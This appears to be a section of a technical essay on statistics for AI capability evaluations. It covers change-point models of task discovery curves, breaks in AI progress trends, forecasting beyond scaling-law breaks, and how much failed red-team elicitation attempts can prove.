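| Change | Finds expected in five days without it | With it | Alarm at | Chance of detecting the change |
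|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total rises to 70 on day 60 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 3 | 97% |
| Rate quadruples on day 60 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3 | 13% |
| Rate quadruples on day 10 | 5.4 | 15.3 | 12 | 84% |

A late rate shift is very hard to detect because few tasks remain to be found at the faster rate. Waiting longer does not help. Over ten days, the evaluator would expect 0.8 finds without the change and 1.7 with it, but the alarm threshold has to rise to four finds, which lowers the chance of detection to 10%. Missing this shift would also do little harm.

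These chances are optimistic because they assume that the evaluator knows a and b exactly, knows when the method changed, and tests only once. Running a 1% test on each of twelve successive five-day blocks gives an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms are also more likely when solutions arrive in clumps. If solutions always arrived in threes, a single clump would set off the day-60 alarm, and the chance of a false alarm would be 14% instead of 1%.

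Detecting a shift is also easier than measuring it. Suppose the evaluator finds seven tasks in the five days after day 60 and knows that b is still 0.05. Those seven are 22% of the tasks that remained, so about 32 remained and the new total is about 70. But a Poisson count of seven has a standard error of about 2.6, and dividing that by 0.22 gives the total a standard error of about 12 tasks. Letting b change as well would make the estimate less certain.

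After an early jump, the first few days of finds may not show which parameter changed. A fourfold increase in the rate on day 10 gives 15.3 expected finds over the next five days, and so does a rise in the total from 40 to 85 at the old rate. Over the following five days, the expected finds are 5.6 if the rate changed and 11.9 if the total did, because a faster search with the smaller total soon runs out of tasks to find. An evaluator who sees an early burst should therefore keep the same set-up for a while, since changing the scaffold again on day 15 would destroy the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

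### Breaks in AI trends

Epoch AI has applied the same kind of search to AI progress as a whole. Its Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. An analysis reported in December 2025 started with 149 models from the previous four years and kept only the 17 that set a new record when they came out.

Epoch AI then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break, excluding the first and last tenth of the period, and the squared error was smallest at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

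| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The two-line model had a lower AIC than a single line (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). These figures imply that adding the break raised 2·ln L by about 9, which is far above 3.84 and close to the textbook search's threshold of 8.7. The 8.7 threshold is meant for sudden steps in long records, so it is only a rough guide for a bend in 17 points.

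Epoch AI also resampled the points 2,000 times, and the two-line model had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. These percentages measure how stable the result is, but finding out how often the same search would select a bend when progress had really followed a straight line would take the kind of simulation described above.

The slope before the break depends on six points. Four of them are from before 2023, and Epoch AI regards scores from that period as highly uncertain, but it reports that leaving out the pre-2023 models does not substantially change the conclusions.

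Epoch AI links the break to reasoning models, but the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the break's date. The mismatch may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. Such lines cannot represent a sudden step, and their closest fit to one is a bend some months earlier. One data point may also have made the estimated date earlier. The December data give Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024, while Epoch AI's later data list a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7.

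A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a step. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a bend, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. To test how well each curve forecast, it fitted the curve to the early data, measured the error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Counting each model release as one step can make more frequent releases look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also ran the analysis with scores filled in for every day and reached the same broad conclusions.

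Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (here, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models did best across the three. These lines showed a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also forecast well on each measure, so the shape of the acceleration remains uncertain.

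The division into reasoning and other models serves as a log entry. It comes from knowledge of how developers built the models, so there is no date to search for. The division is imprecise, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and more computing power per answer within the same few months. The fit can't separate the effects of these changes.

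Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the record score grew by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The two fitted lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, about nine months of progress at the slower rate. This jump is a separate finding from the faster growth, and a method that detects only changes in slope would have merged the two.

Epoch AI's December analysis also found a break in METR's time horizon, with growth becoming 40% faster in October 2024. The fourth measure in the follow-up, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. WeirdML also has only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could easily have missed a break.

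All these studies plot different models by date, whereas the evaluator's curve plots one model against effort. A slope in index points a year is not a detection rate, and the index has no ceiling that corresponds to the total a. The method of searching for τ still applies, with the same pitfalls. But an acceleration in the index could come from better training, more computing power or more researchers, as well as from better elicitation, so the evaluator cannot infer from it that the next scaffold will reveal more tasks in a given model.

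### Acceleration at Anthropic

The latest claimed break is at one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

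The interval does not include uncertainty from the choices made in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The record score on Epoch AI's index, which covers all developers, stayed on a straight line through this period. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and tasks for agents, and Epoch AI's to difficult mathematics.

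Here too, a single jump can be mistaken for a change in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model with no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The estimated change in growth depends strongly on τ, as shown by figures Anthropic produced around the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The later date leaves only about two months after the break, and a single gain of eight points in two months amounts to 48 points a year, even if the next model returns to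 the old trend.

The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two, so it does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

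The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

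### Whether the scale creates the bend

A more basic objection to all these breaks is that nobody knows how to measure equal steps in AI capability. The Capabilities Index assumes that a model with capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, gets a score of

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. With α = 1, moving from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does moving from 73% to 88%. The benchmark results do not establish that these steps are equal. They follow from the choice of this S-shaped formula.

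A different choice of scale could remove the bend. The record stood at about 127 points in April 2024. If every distance above 127 shrinks to 54% of its length, growth of 15.5 points a year becomes 8.3, and the line is straight. The models keep their ranks, and a suitably altered formula would predict exactly the same benchmark scores. Rescaling could also put a bend in a straight line, so a straight line on the index does not prove that progress was steady.

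The timing adds to the suspicion, because many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the subjects that reasoning models are trained on. The newer benchmarks' α values are about 1.5 times those of the older ones. If the formula does not fully correct for this difference, steady improvement will appear to speed up once models reach the newer benchmarks.

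METR's time horizon may have a similar seam. It combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and its growth speeds up at about the point where models finish the short tasks and move on to the longer ones. On long tasks, small gains per step raise the success rate sharply. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because growth in both could speed up for the same reason. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such seam, shows no acceleration, although Epoch AI's explanations for that result are also reasonable.

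Stretching or shrinking the scale cannot change the order of the models, which partly answers this objection. In Epoch AI's later data, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, while the best non-reasoning model released that month scored 135.2. GPT-4.5, the last model to set a record among non-reasoning models, scored 137.6 in February 2025, and the top of its 90% interval is below the bottom of o1's. On any scale that keeps the order, reasoning models were ahead of other models released at the same time.

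This supports a jump in late 2024. It gives less support to the claim that progress has been faster ever since, which depends on the size of the steps between models. The choice of benchmarks is also open to question, since a different mix could have changed the order of the models. Testing every later model on all the tasks in a set chosen before 2024 would give better evidence, but models now solve nearly everything in many of the older sets.

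The evaluator's list of tasks avoids part of this problem. The list stays the same throughout the campaign, and the curve counts solved tasks, so no formula has to convert scores into capability. But all-or-nothing scoring can still create a bend in the curve, because many tasks may cross the threshold together on a date when the log shows only one more small edit to the scaffold. Rerunning the versions of the scaffold from just before and just after that edit on those tasks, with many attempts at each, would show whether the edit produced the gain or was only the last of many that contributed to it.

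## What the data can say before a jump

Every method for detecting or measuring a jump uses data from after the jump. On day 60, the evaluator with forty tasks has no such data, because the scaffold that would raise the total to 70 does not exist yet. The evaluator has only a record of 38 solved tasks and a curve that has nearly levelled off. The evaluator can use this record to estimate fairly well how many more tasks the present methods will solve, but can learn nothing from it about how many a later method would add.

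### The likelihood up to the last day of testing

Let T be the last day of data, and let t1, t2, …, tn be the times at which the evaluator first solved each of n tasks. Separate intervals are independent in an NHPP, so the likelihood is the product of the rates at the n finds and the chance of no other finds, e^(−m(T)):

L = λ(t1) · λ(t2) · … · λ(tn) · e^(−m(T)).

In the general change-point model, a and b take the new values a2 and b2 at τ. The rate is then

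λ(t) = a·b·e^(−bt) for t ≤ τ

λ(t) = b2·(a2 − m(τ))·e^(−b2(t − τ)) for t > τ

If τ lies after T, every find so far came before τ, so every factor in L uses the first line. The expected count m(T) is also the old one, a(1 − e^(−bT)). Substituting both gives

L = a^n · b^n · e^(−b(t1 + t2 + … + tn)) · e^(−a(1 − e^(−bT))).

The probability of the record does not depend on a2 or b2, so the record cannot identify either one. That probability is the same whether the future total is 40, 70 or 7,000. More testing with the same methods would only make the estimates of a and b more precise.

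The same follows for an evaluator who starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible value of the parameters before seeing any data. Suppose that the prior for (a2, b2) is independent of the prior for (a, b). The posterior, the updated probability after seeing the data, is then proportional to

L(a, b) · p(a, b) · p(a2, b2).

The data affect only the product of the first two factors, so the posterior for the later parameters equals their prior, p(a2, b2). A prior can also make a2 depend on a. If the evaluator assumes that a new method will add between 0 and 100% to the total, learning that a is 40 puts a2 between 40 and 80. But the data do not test the assumed range of 0 to 100%.

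The data do provide some information about the change-point τ. A large jump on day 20 would probably have been visible in the record, so a smooth record is evidence against one. But among dates after T, τ drops out of the likelihood just as a2 and b2 do, so the record is equally probable whether the break comes on day 61 or day 600. If the evaluator initially thought a break equally likely on each of 200 days, then after 60 days without one, it is equally likely on each of the remaining 140.

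None of this depends on the Goel–Okumoto curve. The early part can be S-shaped, or allow for tasks of different difficulty, as long as its formula does not contain the later parameters. The rate-shift model uses the same a before and after τ, so early data limit what can come later, to about two more tasks in the example. But that limit comes from assuming that the total stays fixed, and data from before τ cannot test this assumption.

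A model with a future break fits the record exactly as well as one without, but it has three extra parameters. AIC and BIC, the usual scores for comparing models, penalize those parameters. With 60 daily counts, the penalty alone makes the model's AIC 6 points worse and its BIC about 12 points worse. An evaluator could mistake this difference for evidence that no break is coming.

### Two worlds with the same record

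Two worlds could be the same up to day 60. In one, nobody ever finds a better method and the total stays at 40. In the other, someone builds the new scaffold on day 61 and the total rises to 70. On day 60, both evaluators have solved 38 tasks, on the same dates. Any calculation from their records gives the same answer, so under the stopping rule both should stop. If they continued, the first evaluator would expect to have solved 40 tasks by day 115, and the second 68.

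If b is known to be 0.05, the standard 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 28 to 55, which includes 40 but not 70. (It can go below 38 because a is an expected number, and chance may have produced more finds than expected.) In the first world, the interval correctly describes everything the evaluator will ever find. In the second, it correctly describes only what the old methods will find, so reading it as a limit on the system would be badly wrong.

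A more cautious formula cannot produce a useful interval that covers both worlds. Suppose the suite has 200 tasks and nothing rules out a future method that solves them all. A 95% interval for the eventual total must contain the true total at least 95% of the time in every possible world, including the one where it is 200. Records up to day 60 have the same probabilities in all these worlds, so the interval must reach 200 at least 95% of the time even where the total stays at 40. The evaluator would learn little more from such an interval than the size of the suite.

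The estimate for the present methods is still useful. With two tasks expected to remain, there is a 98% chance that no more than five do. This is a good forecast of what another few months with the same prompts and scaffolds would add, and of what an outsider with the same methods and more patience could add. The forecast should be stated with its condition, as "about two more tasks with these methods", because the data don't support the broader claim that "the system can do about 40 of these tasks".

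### Breaks that begin gradually

The proof assumes a sharp break, with a rate before τ that does not depend on the later parameters. Real changes may start gradually, in which case the data from before the main rise contain some information about it. Researchers have studied this for neural scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, training data or training compute grows.

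Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula made of straight lines on a log-log plot, joined by smooth bends. With one bend and the letters changed to avoid a clash, it is

y = A + B·x^(−c) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f).

Here y is the error, x is the quantity that grows, and A is the lowest value y can reach. The slope is c before the break at x = d, where it changes by g. The width of the bend is f, and a small f gives a sharp corner.

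The last factor determines how much warning there is. When g = 1 and x = d/2, halfway to the break, a wide bend (f = 1) makes the factor 1/1.5, so the reducible error, y − A, is already a third lower than the first line alone would give. With a sharp bend (f = 0.1), it is only 0.01% lower, a difference that random variation between training runs would easily hide. As f approaches zero, this early difference disappears and the formula behaves like the change-point model.

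Caballero and colleagues' formula predicted held-out points better than four rivals on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, so a generally poor model does not explain its failures near sharp breaks. When a small network learns to add four-digit numbers, for example, its error starts to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. The researchers averaged more than a thousand training runs at each data size, yet they could predict the rest of the curve only when they included points from 720 examples or more, well past the break.

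They then removed the noise by generating points from the fitted formula. Even then, they needed points up to 415 examples, almost at the break, to predict the curve beyond it. They conclude that nobody currently has a way to predict a curve beyond a sharp break that lies far enough outside the data.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extend this to several quantities that grow at once, such as model size and training steps. A break is then a boundary in the space of possible settings. They found that predicting beyond the boundary requires a "sufficiently small" shortest distance between it and the convex hull of the fitted points (the smallest region without dents that contains them all). They tested the extended formula on a puzzle whose answer depends on 4 of 40 binary digits. Networks learning this puzzle show no visible progress for the first few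 hundred steps, but the formula still predicted the later fall in error when fitted to suitable points. The paper gives no number for "sufficiently small", so the condition is more useful for explaining a failed prediction afterwards than for warning of one in advance.

When an evaluator can vary several settings, a break that is far from the data along one setting may be close along another. Running more attempts might show no sign of the break even though allowing longer attempts would show a clear one, which is a reason to vary more than one setting. A scaffold that nobody has built has no such distance from the data, because it isn't a larger amount of anything the evaluator already varies.

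Probability forecasts have the same gap. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a network on artificial scaling curves, many with random breaks, to give a range of possible continuations for a real curve. They point out that a flat stretch can mean either that the error has stopped falling or that a sharp fall is still to come. But in training, they allowed no new break in a falling curve after the last point the network saw. With such breaks, they write, "almost anything could happen", and the forecasts would be very uncertain and perform poorly. The choice is sensible for their purpose, but the network's range for a falling curve therefore assumes no new break.

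A change can be expected in one case. Some curves get worse for a while as models grow, but other curves suggest that they will eventually improve again. A network trained on such curves can predict the turn, though not exactly where it will occur. Because this information comes from other curves, an evaluator who wants to know about a jump in one system should probably look at other systems.

### When slow progress prompts a new method

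Testers often change their method because the old one has stopped producing results. Huang gives the example of a manager who brings in an automated tool when the project is short of its reliability target. In such cases, the date of the change is partly predictable from the discovery curve.

Suppose the team starts work on a new scaffold after 14 days without a newly solved task. At day 30, the model predicts an average of 4.5 newly solved tasks in the next 14 days, so the chance of solving none is about 1%. At day 60, it predicts an average of 1.0, and the chance of solving none is 37%. An outsider who knew the team's rule and saw its curve could predict with some confidence that the team would change its method soon after day 60.

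This makes τ more predictable, but not a2 or b2. The likelihood gains a factor for each day on which the team did not switch, and that factor depends on the record and the team's rule for switching. As long as the rule does not depend on how good the next scaffold will be, a2 and b2 still do not appear in the likelihood. The curve can therefore help to predict when the team will look for a better method, but not whether it will find one.

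A team might instead wait to switch until a new scaffold has done well in private trials. The decision to switch then gives some information about a2, but that information comes from the trials, not from the flattening curve. Some changes also come from outside the team, since another developer may publish a new prompt or scaffold on any day, regardless of how many tasks this team has solved lately.

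### Learning from weaker models

Once a technique exists, researchers can try it on many models and see how its benefit changes with the models' general ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this for chain-of-thought prompting. They collected the scores of 77 publicly available models on standard benchmarks and reduced each model's scores to three numbers, which kept about 97% of the variation between models. They fitted two S-shaped curves that predict GSM8K scores from those numbers, one for prompts with bare answers and one for prompts with worked examples. At a given level of ability, the gap between the curves is the expected gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

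They fitted both curves to 47 weaker models, each trained with no more compute than Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate with and without the technique, and more reliable than predictions from training compute or model size alone. The same approach worked for taking the most common of several answers, a method whose benefit increased less as models improved.

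Researchers who test formulas on existing models can unintentionally tune the formulas to fit those models. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their formulas for a set of tasks on which ability seems to appear suddenly in May 2024, then later checked them against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. The forecasts held up, but the check only covered models available by 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so it did not test whether the formulas would still work after that change.

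The approach works best when some of the weaker models already do slightly better than chance. Similarly, Caballero and colleagues say that predicting past a break requires some data from near it. If every available model scores at chance, the curve is flat and there is no upward trend to extrapolate.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial way around this. Many scores stay at chance until models reach a certain quality and then start to rise. They measured quality by L, the model's average error in predicting text during its initial training, and described the rise as

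score = S·max(E − L, 0) + F,

where F is the flat starting score, S the slope, and E the value of L at which the rise begins. Training a model further on examples of the task (fine-tuning) moved this point, so that weaker models began to improve, and more examples moved it further. With D examples the point was close to

E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted constants. By following this curve back down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they could estimate where the rise would begin without fine-tuning.

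They fitted the formula on models with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the estimates came close to the point at which ability first appeared. On GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they could successfully predict that point from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On the other two benchmarks, they needed models trained with about half.

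Snell and colleagues could also include the flat scores of models without fine-tuning, but these made little difference to accuracy. Like the evaluator's sixty days without a break, they show only that the rise has not begun yet. The useful information came from fine-tuning the models and seeing which ones responded.

An evaluator can borrow this idea by fine-tuning the system on a few hundred examples similar to an unsolved task. If the system then succeeds, a better prompt or scaffold may later get the same result without the training. Failure is weaker evidence that none will. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out existing abilities or speeds up the learning of new ones, and they suspect that it works less well for agents that must combine many skills. The method's fourfold lead in compute is also smaller than the roughly ninefold gain from chain-of-thought prompting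 on GSM8K, so a technique with a gain that large could reveal abilities the method would not have forecast.

### How such forecasts have held up

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) later tested whether ceilings estimated from one generation of models hold for the next. They defined the ceiling as the score that only 2% of fine-tuned models exceed at each level of training compute. They fitted it to models from one period and measured the share of models from the next period that exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, that share was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On hard competition maths, too many models exceeded the ceiling, which kept rising over time.

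In a separate fit to models from 2022 to 2026, the estimated maths ceiling for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94%. As a limit on models of that size, the first figure was 91 points too low. Better elicitation is only one possible cause of the rise, because this fit holds model size fixed but not training compute, and newer models of the same size may have had much more training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, the ceiling rose from 15% to 52%.

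Weaker models did not always show signs of a jump, either. Among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves, the maths ceiling rose mainly at high levels of training compute, with little sign of a general rise at lower levels. They note that a new kind of training could raise any of their ceilings, and that too many models would then beat the ceiling in the next period. This check can therefore detect a jump only after it has happened.

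In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast SWE-bench Verified scores under two assumptions about elicitation. In February 2025 they predicted that scores at the start of 2026 would be 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best public ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved about 33% of the tasks in their simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. On Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, probably because people had put less work into scaffolds for it. A small gap between ordinary and best elicitation can therefore reflect how little work has gone into improving elicitation.

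The higher forecast assumes that scaffolds will keep improving roughly as they had before. It leaves out the longer thinking that reasoning models had introduced five months earlier. Pimpale and colleagues warned that both figures might be too low for that reason. They knew about the new method but had too little data to include it in the trend.

### What the evaluator can know about a method

How much the evaluator can know depends mostly on how far a method has already travelled:

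| State of the method | Evidence about its effect on this system | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet invented | None from this system's discovery curve; at best, the record of earlier inventions | State the result as conditional on present methods |
| Invented, but untried on this system | Its description, and perhaps a gain on one or two other systems | Try it |
| Tried on a range of weaker models | A trend in the gain as models improve | Extrapolate the trend, then check it on this system |

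Chain-of-thought prompting has been in each of the three rows at different times. Before Nye and colleagues tried the scratchpad in 2021, an evaluator had little basis for guessing what such a prompt would do. After Wei and colleagues published their results in 2022, anyone with access to another large model could test the method on it in an afternoon. By 2024 there were enough results for Ruan and colleagues to predict the method's gain on a stronger model before testing it.

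Ignorance in the second row is the easiest to remove, because the evaluator can run a trial and measure the gain. Gains on one or two other systems are a poor guide, as SWE-agent's uneven results showed. A flattened discovery curve doesn't justify leaving a published scaffold untried, because the curve includes no data on that scaffold.

Extrapolation can mislead even in the third row's case. Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered the smallest PaLM model's score, so a trend fitted only to models that weak would have pointed in the wrong direction. Extrapolation needs at least a few models on which the technique has started to work.

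### How far a failed attempt can move belief

The same limit applies when the evaluator is not fitting a curve but asking whether a system has one dangerous ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a result can tell an evaluator who tries to provoke harmful behaviour. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the system is dangerous and H0 that it is acceptable. A result changes the odds between them by the factor

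Λ = P(result | H1)/P(result | H0).

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest change in the odds that a single result could produce within a fixed testing budget. It is measured in bits, and each bit doubles or halves the odds.

Suppose that one run of a testing procedure provokes the behaviour with probability q1 if H1 is true and q0 if H0 is true. After n independent runs without success,

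Λ = [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, a single failed run divides the odds of danger by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If both are 0.9, Λ is exactly 1 and the failure is no evidence. So even when a procedure usually succeeds against dangerous systems, its failure is evidence against danger only if it succeeds less often against acceptable ones.

Failures can be strong evidence about whether the present scaffold can solve a task. A system that could solve the task in 3% of attempts would fail all 200 attempts only 0.2% of the time, so 200 failures give almost 9 bits of evidence in favor of a system that never solves it. Now suppose H1 is that a scaffold built after day 60 will solve the task, and H0 is that no scaffold ever will, with the present scaffold failing every time in both cases. The 200 failures are equally likely under H1 and H0, so Λ is 1 and they give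 zero bits of evidence. A larger budget or a different way of scoring the same attempts would not change this.

Adding teams helps only if they use different methods. When a tester adapts each attempt to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one run, even if it includes hundreds of attempts, so five separate teams count as five runs. But if all five know only the present scaffolds, each has the same chance of failing whether or not a future scaffold would succeed, so their combined results provide zero bits of information about whether it would.

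Measuring q1 requires a positive control, a reference system known to have the ability. The evaluator runs the same procedure on it and records how often the ability shows. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report that rate. Even a perfect reference system would not help with a method that nobody has invented, because there is no procedure to run on it.

Kaur also says that a failed test is almost no evidence about whether a system is incapable under every elicitation procedure. This is right for a rare behaviour that the test would probably miss anyway, but too strong as a general rule. Suppose that before testing, an evaluator gives a 30% chance that present methods can elicit an ability, 20% that only an undiscovered method could, and 50% that nothing could. If a thorough test that would almost certainly succeed in the first case fails, the other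 two possibilities remain at odds of 20 to 50, so the chance that some method could elicit the ability falls from 50% to 29%. More testing with present methods cannot lower it further. To refine the estimate, the evaluator has to try a different method or find better grounds for the 20%.

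## Putting a probability on jumps that have not happened

Economists often have to forecast a series whose behaviour may change before the forecast date. An interest rate can follow one pattern for a decade and then switch to another, and data from the old pattern don't show what the new one will be. But if the series has switched several times before, a forecaster can estimate how often it switches and how much it changes each time, then assume that the next switch will resemble the earlier ones. An evaluator can use past elicitation techniques in the same way to estimate how often sudden gains occur and how large they are, which can't be estimated from a single discovery curve.

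### Forecasting interest rates across breaks

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, set out such a method in a working paper, and Pesaran and colleagues published the final version in 2006. They divide a series into regimes, which are stretches of time with constant parameters. For an interest rate y, the model in regime j is

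y(t) = c_j + φ_j · y(t − 1) + σ_j · ε(t).

Here c_j is a constant, φ_j is the share of last month's rate that carries over, and σ_j is the typical size of the random shocks ε(t).

The method assumes that the parameters of every regime, past or future, come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution from the past regimes. It also assumes that the present regime has a probability p of continuing from one month to the next, so it survives h more months with probability p^h. The forecast is then an average over the possible dates of a break. With at most one break in the next h months, it is

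p^h · f_0 + Σ p^(j−1) · (1 − p) · f_j, summed over j = 1 to h,

where f_0 is the forecast if no break occurs and f_j is the forecast if one occurs in month j. To get f_j, the method draws new parameters from the common distribution. The full version allows for several breaks.

Past regimes are more helpful for forecasting when they were alike. If they had similar parameters, the common distribution is narrow and the forecast stays fairly precise even after a break. If they differed widely, the forecaster learns mainly that the next regime's parameters could take almost any value. Without a common distribution, past regimes don't help at all. *The contribution of structural break models to forecasting macroeconomic series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2015) points out that if regimes are independent, the estimate for a regime that has not begun equals the forecaster's prior. The evaluator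 had the same problem with a2 and b2.

Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. The data from July 1947 to December 1997 best supported six breaks, with regimes lasting 3 to 13 years. The carry-over φ varied only from 0.89 to 1.01, but the variance of the shocks varied by a factor of more than 150. Past regimes were therefore a good guide to the rate's persistence after a break but a poor guide to its volatility.

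The last regime had run for about 99 months by the end of 1997. With the neutral prior that Pesaran and colleagues start from, p, the chance that the regime continues for another month, averages 0.985, and the chance of another 60 months without a break is about 49%. They then forecast the interest rate for each of those 60 months.

| Forecast made in December 1997 | Typical error, in percentage points | Outcomes outside the 90% range, 1998–2002 | Outcomes outside it, 2001–2002 |
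|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no new break | 1.58 | 35% | 67% |
| Averaged over possible breaks | 1.37 | 18% | 0% |

A perfect 90% range would miss 10% of the outcomes. Three standard methods had typical errors of 2.0 to 2.1 points. One used all the data, one used only the last five years, and one used all the data but gave more weight to recent months.

The test is less informative than 60 forecasts would suggest, because the forecasts all start from the same month and the rate fell sharply only once, after 2000. The method did well partly because a break occurred. If the last regime had continued, allowing for a break would have made the forecast needlessly vague.

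Bauwens and colleagues ran a much larger test on 60 American economic series from 1959 to 2011. About three quarters of the series had at least one break. Models that allow for breaks gave the most accurate single-number forecasts for 85% of the quarterly series one quarter ahead, and for 67% of the monthly series. But most of the improvements were under 5%, and the average improvement was not statistically significant.

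The ranking reversed when Bauwens and colleagues scored each model by the probability density it had assigned to the actual outcome. Models without a break process then did best on roughly 80% of the quarterly series and nearly all the monthly ones, although these average differences were not significant either. Many of the best-scoring models were simple ones refitted to a recent window of data, which adapt soon after a break but do not anticipate it. An evaluator wants a probability more than a point forecast, so this result is a reason for caution about models with a break process.

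### The evaluator's past jumps

For elicitation, a regime is the time between one major new technique and the next. Each new technique gives the discovery curve a new total and perhaps a new detection rate, and the evaluator estimates the distribution of these values from past techniques. If jumps arrive at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of no jump in h years is e^(−λh), which corresponds to p^h.

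Suppose that the evaluator with forty tasks looks back over four years and counts three jumps. All the numbers in this calculation are inventions, including the count. The estimated rate is 3/4 = 0.75 jumps a year, which gives a chance of at least one in the next year of

1 − e^(−0.75) ≈ 53%.

Three jumps in four years are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A 90% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.9 jumps a year. At the low rate, three or more jumps in four years would happen only 5% of the time, as would three or fewer at the high rate. The chance of at least one jump in the next year could therefore be anywhere from about 18% to 86%.

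If each jump makes 30 more tasks reachable, as the scaffold on day 61 did, the evaluator should expect jumps to add about 22 tasks (0.75 × 30) within a year, while the fitted curve alone predicts 2.

| Jumps a year | Tasks added by each | Chance of a jump within a year | Expected tasks from jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 30 | 53% | 22.5 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 18% | 6 |
| 1.94 | 30 | 86% | 58 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 53% | 7.5 |
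| 0.75 | 60 | 53% | 45 |

The rate of jumps matters most here. Moving it across its interval changes the expected number of tasks almost tenfold, compared with sixfold for the range of jump sizes in the table. That range is a guess, though, and a wider one could make size matter more. The detection rate hardly matters over a year. For a team working every day, halving it from 0.05 to 0.025 a day would lower the number of these tasks found by the end of the year from about 21 to 20.

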